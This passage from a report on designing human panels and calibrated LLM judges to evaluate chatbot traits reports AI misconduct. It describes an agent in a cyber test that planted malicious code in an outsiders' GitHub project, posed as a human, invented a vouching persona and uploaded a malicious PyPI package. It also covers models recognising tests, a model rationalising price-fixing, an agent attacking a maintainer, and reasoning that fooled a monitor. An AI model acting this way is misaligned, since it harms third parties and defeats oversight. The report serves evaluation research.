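Suppose the three standard deviations are 1.5, 0.8 and 1.5 points, illustrative figures that a pilot study would have to replace. With 24 scenarios read once, the three parts of V are 0.094, 0.064 and 0.009, and the margin is 1.13 points. With 12 scenarios read twice, the number of readings and the last part stay the same, but the first part doubles to 0.188 because rereading adds no information about other situations. The margin therefore grows to 1.42 points.

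| Design | Hours | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 scenarios, 10 assessors, two readings | 160 | 1.42 |
| 24 scenarios, 10 assessors, one reading | 160 | 1.13 |
| 48 scenarios, 10 assessors who each read half | 160 | 0.96 |
| 24 scenarios, 20 assessors, one reading | 320 | 1.00 |
| 48 scenarios, 10 assessors, one reading | 320 | 0.94 |

The third design is efficient if scenarios are easy to write. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for food, called a balanced incomplete block design, in which each taster tries only a planned subset of the products. For chatbots, each assessor should read all four models' conversations for every scenario in their half, to keep the comparison between models fair. Having everybody read all 48 would double the hours and reduce the margin by only 0.02 points. With ten assessors, the margin could not fall below 0.70 however many scenarios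 were used, because the assessors would still differ in their views of each model.

All of this assumes that every scenario gives the attribute a chance to appear. A model can't give way on facts unless the user disputes one. If only three of the 24 scenarios included a dispute, the margin for that attribute would be 2.6 points, too wide for most decisions. A scenario should therefore test several attributes. For example, a user could present a flawed plan, reject a correct criticism of it and then say they will invest their savings, which would test whether the model praises the plan, gives way on the criticism and endorses the investment.

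Assessors still need to reread some conversations to check whether each of them is consistent. If every assessor reread eight conversations on another day, labelled with new codes, this would add 80 readings, or about 13 hours.

### Setting the limit before seeing the scores

A panel could make it easier for OpenAI to keep its promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence, if the company decides beforehand which score would stop a launch. Otherwise, a team that wants to release a model can find a reason to set the limit higher.

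The panel's job is to describe replies, so someone else should choose the limit. The developer could show specialists, such as clinicians or financial advisers, replies that the panel has already scored and ask which would be unacceptable. Suppose they conclude that a rise of two points in endorsement would be dangerous. The developer could then adopt one of two rules. The lenient rule blocks a candidate only if its score exceeds the current model's by more than the 1.13-point margin. The strict rule releases a candidate only if the panel can rule out a rise of two points, which requires a measured rise below 0.87.

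| True rise | Chance of release, lenient rule | Chance of release, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 97.5% | 93% |
| 1 point | 59% | 41% |
| 2 points | 7% | 2.5% |

The rules look similar here because the panel is fairly precise. If the margin were 2.6 points, as it was for the attribute that appeared in only three scenarios, the lenient rule would release a dangerous candidate 68% of the time, and the strict rule would block a harmless one equally often. A developer that wants to launch therefore benefits from imprecise measurement under the lenient rule but has a reason to pay for a better panel under the strict one.

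The strict rule shouldn't apply to all eight attributes. If their errors were independent, an unchanged model would fail on at least one of them 43% of the time. It would be better to name one or two that can block a launch and use the others to understand what changed. The developer also needs a fixed upper limit on endorsement, since five updates in a row could each raise it by one point and still pass a comparison with the previous version. Stored reference replies would keep the scale steady enough to apply that limit from year to year.

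### Finding out how often the panel is wrong

A panel can measure its false alarm rate by scoring the current model twice, using new conversations and a different set of codes each time. Any difference it reports between the two sets of scores is a mistake. Adding this hidden duplicate would bring the total to 1,200 readings, or 200 hours.

One such test can reveal a serious problem but can't establish how often the panel raises false alarms. If a panel raised none in 20 comparisons, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. To estimate the rate, developers would have to keep the results over many releases. In the meantime, an analyst could shuffle the two models' labels within each scenario to see how large a difference chance can produce. Shuffling can't detect a flaw in the procedure, such as codes that the assessors have learned to recognise.

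Duplicates also make the task look slightly easier than it is, so the false-alarm rate measured with them is a lower limit. Two copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses in every scenario, and their responses differ only by chance. Two different versions might be equally flattering on average, with one flattering people about their writing and the other about their investments. A panel that happened to read more scenarios about writing could then report a difference in the average where there was none.

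### Calibrating an LLM judge

A panel reads only 96 conversations for each comparison, too few to cover everything a chatbot might do, but the developer can use its scores to check a judge that reads thousands. The judge would first score the panel's conversations, using the same definitions and reference replies. The developer would then compare the two sets of scores separately for each attribute.

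Kiuchi and colleagues' data illustrate why a judge needs this check. Four language models scored the same counselling sessions as the experts. These are the averages for the two GPT-4 counsellors, one with the minimal instruction and one with detailed steps:

| | Overall quality, minimal | Overall quality, detailed | Partnership, minimal | Partnership, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
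| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

All four judges scored overall quality far too high. Three of them also ranked the counsellors in the opposite order to the experts, although one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, did so by a trivial margin. All four got the order right on partnership, which is defined more narrowly. With only six sessions per counsellor, the exact figures are uncertain.

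Subtracting the same amount from all of a judge's scores would correct its generosity but leave the order wrong. The correction therefore has to be separate for each model:

corrected average = judge's average over all conversations + average of (panel score − judge score),

where the second average covers only the conversations that both have scored. Suppose a judge gives a candidate an average of 5.0 for praise over 5,000 conversations. On the 24 that the panel also read, the judge's average is 4.8 and the panel's is 3.9. The correction is −0.9, and the candidate's corrected score is 4.1.

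A good judge would also make the comparison more precise. If its scores accounted for 64% of the variation between scenarios, the margin in the 24-scenario design would fall from 1.13 to about 0.91 points. It still couldn't fall below 0.70, because the correction depends on the same ten assessors.

The correction is reliable only for conversations like those the panel has read. A judge calibrated on business plans may be wrong about medical advice, so the panel should also read a random sample from each new kind of scenario. The sample should include conversations the judge did not flag, because reading only flagged ones would not show what the judge missed.

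A judge also can't learn an attribute from people who don't agree on it. In Kumar and colleagues' study, language models tended to agree more with experts on the qualities where experts agreed more with each other, and the two sets of kappas had a correlation of 0.67. When a judge and a panel disagree, the developer should first check whether the assessors agree with each other. If they don't, the attribute probably needs a better definition or reference standard before anyone adjusts the judge.

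## Which safety-relevant traits could a panel miss?

A panel can score only what appears in the conversations it reads. Flattery always appears there, because an assessor can point to the words that overpraise a business plan, for example. Other dangerous traits are less visible in conversations, or not visible at all.

| Trait | Can a reader see it in one conversation? | What the panel would need |
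|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Yes | Work of known quality |
| Moralising | Yes | A harmless request |
| Emotional pressure | Usually, but it may build up slowly | Long conversations |
| False confidence | Only if the reader knows the facts | A checked answer |
| Sabotage during a long task | Rarely | A record of every action, and expert readers |
| Misconduct after a rare trigger | Only if the trigger occurs | The trigger |
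| A concealed aim | Perhaps never | Evidence other than the replies |

A panel can miss false confidence, because a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can sound as calm and precise as one that gives the right dose. A short test can miss emotional pressure, since a chatbot might not plead with a user to stay until they have talked for weeks. Petrova and Burden report that scenarios with several turns of rising pressure reveal tendencies that single questions don't.

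A concealed aim is the hardest trait for a panel to detect. One model that Kempf and colleagues tested had learned to assume that its user was a woman but never said so in its replies. A model whose aim conflicted with its developer's wishes might also avoid discussing that aim when assessors asked about it.

A developer can estimate how often a panel misses such aims by training one into a copy of the model and asking the panel to find it. Automated tools should get the same task. The comparison must account for what each can access, because someone who reads only replies has much less evidence than someone who can search the training data or use a diff tool on the model's internal activity.

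### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that at least one of n conversations contains it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A panel that reads 240 conversations with a model has a 21% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. With only 24 conversations per model, as in the protocol above, the chance is 2.4%. Adding assessors doesn't raise these chances if they all read the same conversations. For a 95% chance, the panel would need to read about 3,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, even if only one person read each conversation.

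The assessors also have to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If they notice only half of the cases, the chance of finding one in 240 conversations falls from 21% to 11%.

Suppose that the panel reads all 240 and finds nothing. To see how common the behaviour could still be, an analyst can look for the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

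This is about 1.25% for 240 conversations and about 12% for 24. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one conversation a week, a fault in 1.25% of conversations would affect more than six million users a week.

These limits apply only to conversations like the ones the panel read. If a model misbehaves only when a user mentions a particular company, and none of the scenarios mentions the company, 240 clean conversations provide no evidence about that fault. If somebody thinks to test that trigger, a single conversation may be enough to reveal the fault.

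An LLM judge can look for rare behaviour in far more text than a panel can read. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the real internet and attacked somebody's systems during training or testing. An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

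But automated searches can miss incidents too. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set with internet access that contained one of the four incidents.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, using software tools to complete long tasks instead of talking with a user. Each had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

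In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried the permitted routes and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code for the machine to download in a GitHub project belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test.

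According to Bot Mutiny's news account, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 then opened a GitHub account, proposed the malicious change and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human. After another developer warned the maintainers about the code, Mythos 5 invented a second person to vouch for the code. The maintainers never accepted the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

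Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of the simulation, so it might simply have misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In each trial, they then either let Mythos 5 continue, with software simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

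After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models.

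Timing seems to matter as well. Bot Mutiny reports replays that Anthropic ran from different points in the incident, without real internet access. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum", which would also explain why AISI's additions, made when the model was about to submit its code, had so little effect.

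A panel that asked Mythos 5 about such an attack would probably have received a sensible answer, so candour and caution in conversation don't necessarily predict how a model will act as an agent. But the experiments compare the model's conduct only with its answers about one attack, so they can't rule out that some other conversational trait would have given a warning.

The same gap appears outside cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Anthropic (2026) also cites a case from outside testing, in which the maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

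### Would other tests have done better?

Anthropic's own checks before release did not predict the problem either. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. AISI later gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and found a large difference between these two. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for holding back that appeared in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

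| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
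| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

Each percentage also depends on the scenarios. When Anthropic simulated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. The rates for the last two models are far higher than AISI's 1% and 0.3%, although the two organisations did not measure exactly the same conduct.

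In a suitable scenario, a panel wouldn't need many samples. If a model attempted an attack in 60% of runs, five independent runs would include at least one attempt 99% of the time. But most of Opus 4.8's runs reached a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. One run of that length would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Assessors would need software to select passages, and would miss any attack outside those passages. They would also need to know enough about computer security to recognise an attack.

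### When a model recognises the test

A test may not show how a model behaves elsewhere if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its conduct, or attack more freely if it believes everything around it is simulated and so expects to do no harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of both. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have suggested the answer in some cases. Even so, a model's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed it.

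The newer Claude models attacked less, but they also recognised the test much more often. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model recognises a share w of tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at rate r in the others, the measured rate is

m = (1 − w)r.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests and misbehaves only in the rest, which it takes to be real. If it misbehaves in 1% of all tests, it misbehaves in 10% of the ones it takes to be real.

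XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' results differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, since models showed less biased reasoning on a separate test when it added more alignment exercises to training, but a model might recognise that test too. Both explanations could be partly right, and the results so far don't show how much each contributes.

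Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

A model can also mistake real events for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76% of its internal traffic, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation. They therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

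### Would a natural conversation help?

The wording of a question can influence a model even if the model doesn't recognise the question as a test. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter essay gives the example of a benchmark question in which a traveller to Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. Animal advocates write most of the texts that compare the two, so the question points towards an ethical answer. DeepSeek v3's reasoning began with a statement that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice. A real traveller might be more likely to raise the subject during a longer conversation about flights and hotels.

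An assessor could have that longer conversation, which is an advantage over a list of isolated questions. Assessors can change the subject, misunderstand an answer or return to a point ten minutes later. But they also work from briefs, and an assessor following the one about the flawed business plan may seem as artificial as the traveller with the elephants. The protocol's other scenarios use messages written in advance, so they have the same weakness as any scripted test.

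Nobody yet knows whether models would recognise a panel's conversations as tests less often than automated ones. A developer could find out by asking the model, after each conversation, what its purpose was. The developer should also ask after ordinary conversations with users who have agreed to take part, since some models may answer "a test" whenever they are asked. If the model gave that answer for 40% of panel conversations and 38% of ordinary ones, it would show little ability to tell them apart. If the figures were 80% and 10%, the developer should distrust low scores for flattery, because the model may have flattered less when it recognised a test.

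A model's answers may depend on its audience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm from one of its attacks when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Assessors might therefore get different answers if they introduce themselves as safety testers than if they behave like customers.

Natural conversation would in any case do nothing to reveal traits that appear only when a model works as an agent.

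### Noticing what nobody thought to test

Despite these gaps, people can notice a change that nobody has named, as some of OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o felt slightly off. An automated evaluation, by contrast, usually measures a behaviour somebody has already thought of. For example, after its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic added its first cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

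UK AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems during a routine evaluation, according to its *Incident Report*. The team was watching network activity outside the test rather than assessing replies, so the case supports having alert people around more than it supports using panels.

To catch unexpected traits, a panel needs a score sheet with an open entry, like the "Other" line on a food panel's score sheet. Assessors could use it to record anything odd, along with the passage that prompted it. If several assessors independently recorded the same habit, the developer could define it and use software to search for it in thousands of conversations. Assessors' hunches would be worth following up even if they were often wrong, as long as checking them took little effort.

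A model can also charm its assessors. In Rehani and colleagues' research, people tended to trust a chatbot more when they found it more excited. This kind of halo effect could lead an assessor to overlook false confidence in a model that was pleasant to talk to. If other people scored the recorded conversation, they wouldn't be flattered personally, but they might still like the model's manner.

Persuasive reasoning can also mislead software monitors. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic found, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic later gave the transcript to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

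The company made a similar mistake in July, when it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased, and that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements. Assessors should be equally careful about concluding that a chatbot is frank because it describes itself that way.

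Panelists may also gradually get used to a model. After reading hundreds of flattering replies, they may start to regard moderate praise as normal and give it a lower flattery score. If the whole panel drifts together, its members will still agree with each other, and the developer may think the model has improved. Scoring two versions in the same sessions largely protects the comparison between them, because the drift affects both. But a model's score could still fall under a fixed upper limit on flattery just because the panel has become more lenient.

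Recruiting new assessors for every round would reduce the drift, but the panel could lose the kind of skill that Russell and colleagues found in frequent users of language models. A panel leader could instead keep the experienced assessors and mix old replies, under new codes, into each round. If replies that averaged 6 for praise in January averaged 5 in June, the panel's standards would have shifted by a point. A few newcomers, trained on the original reference replies, could also score the same samples as a check.
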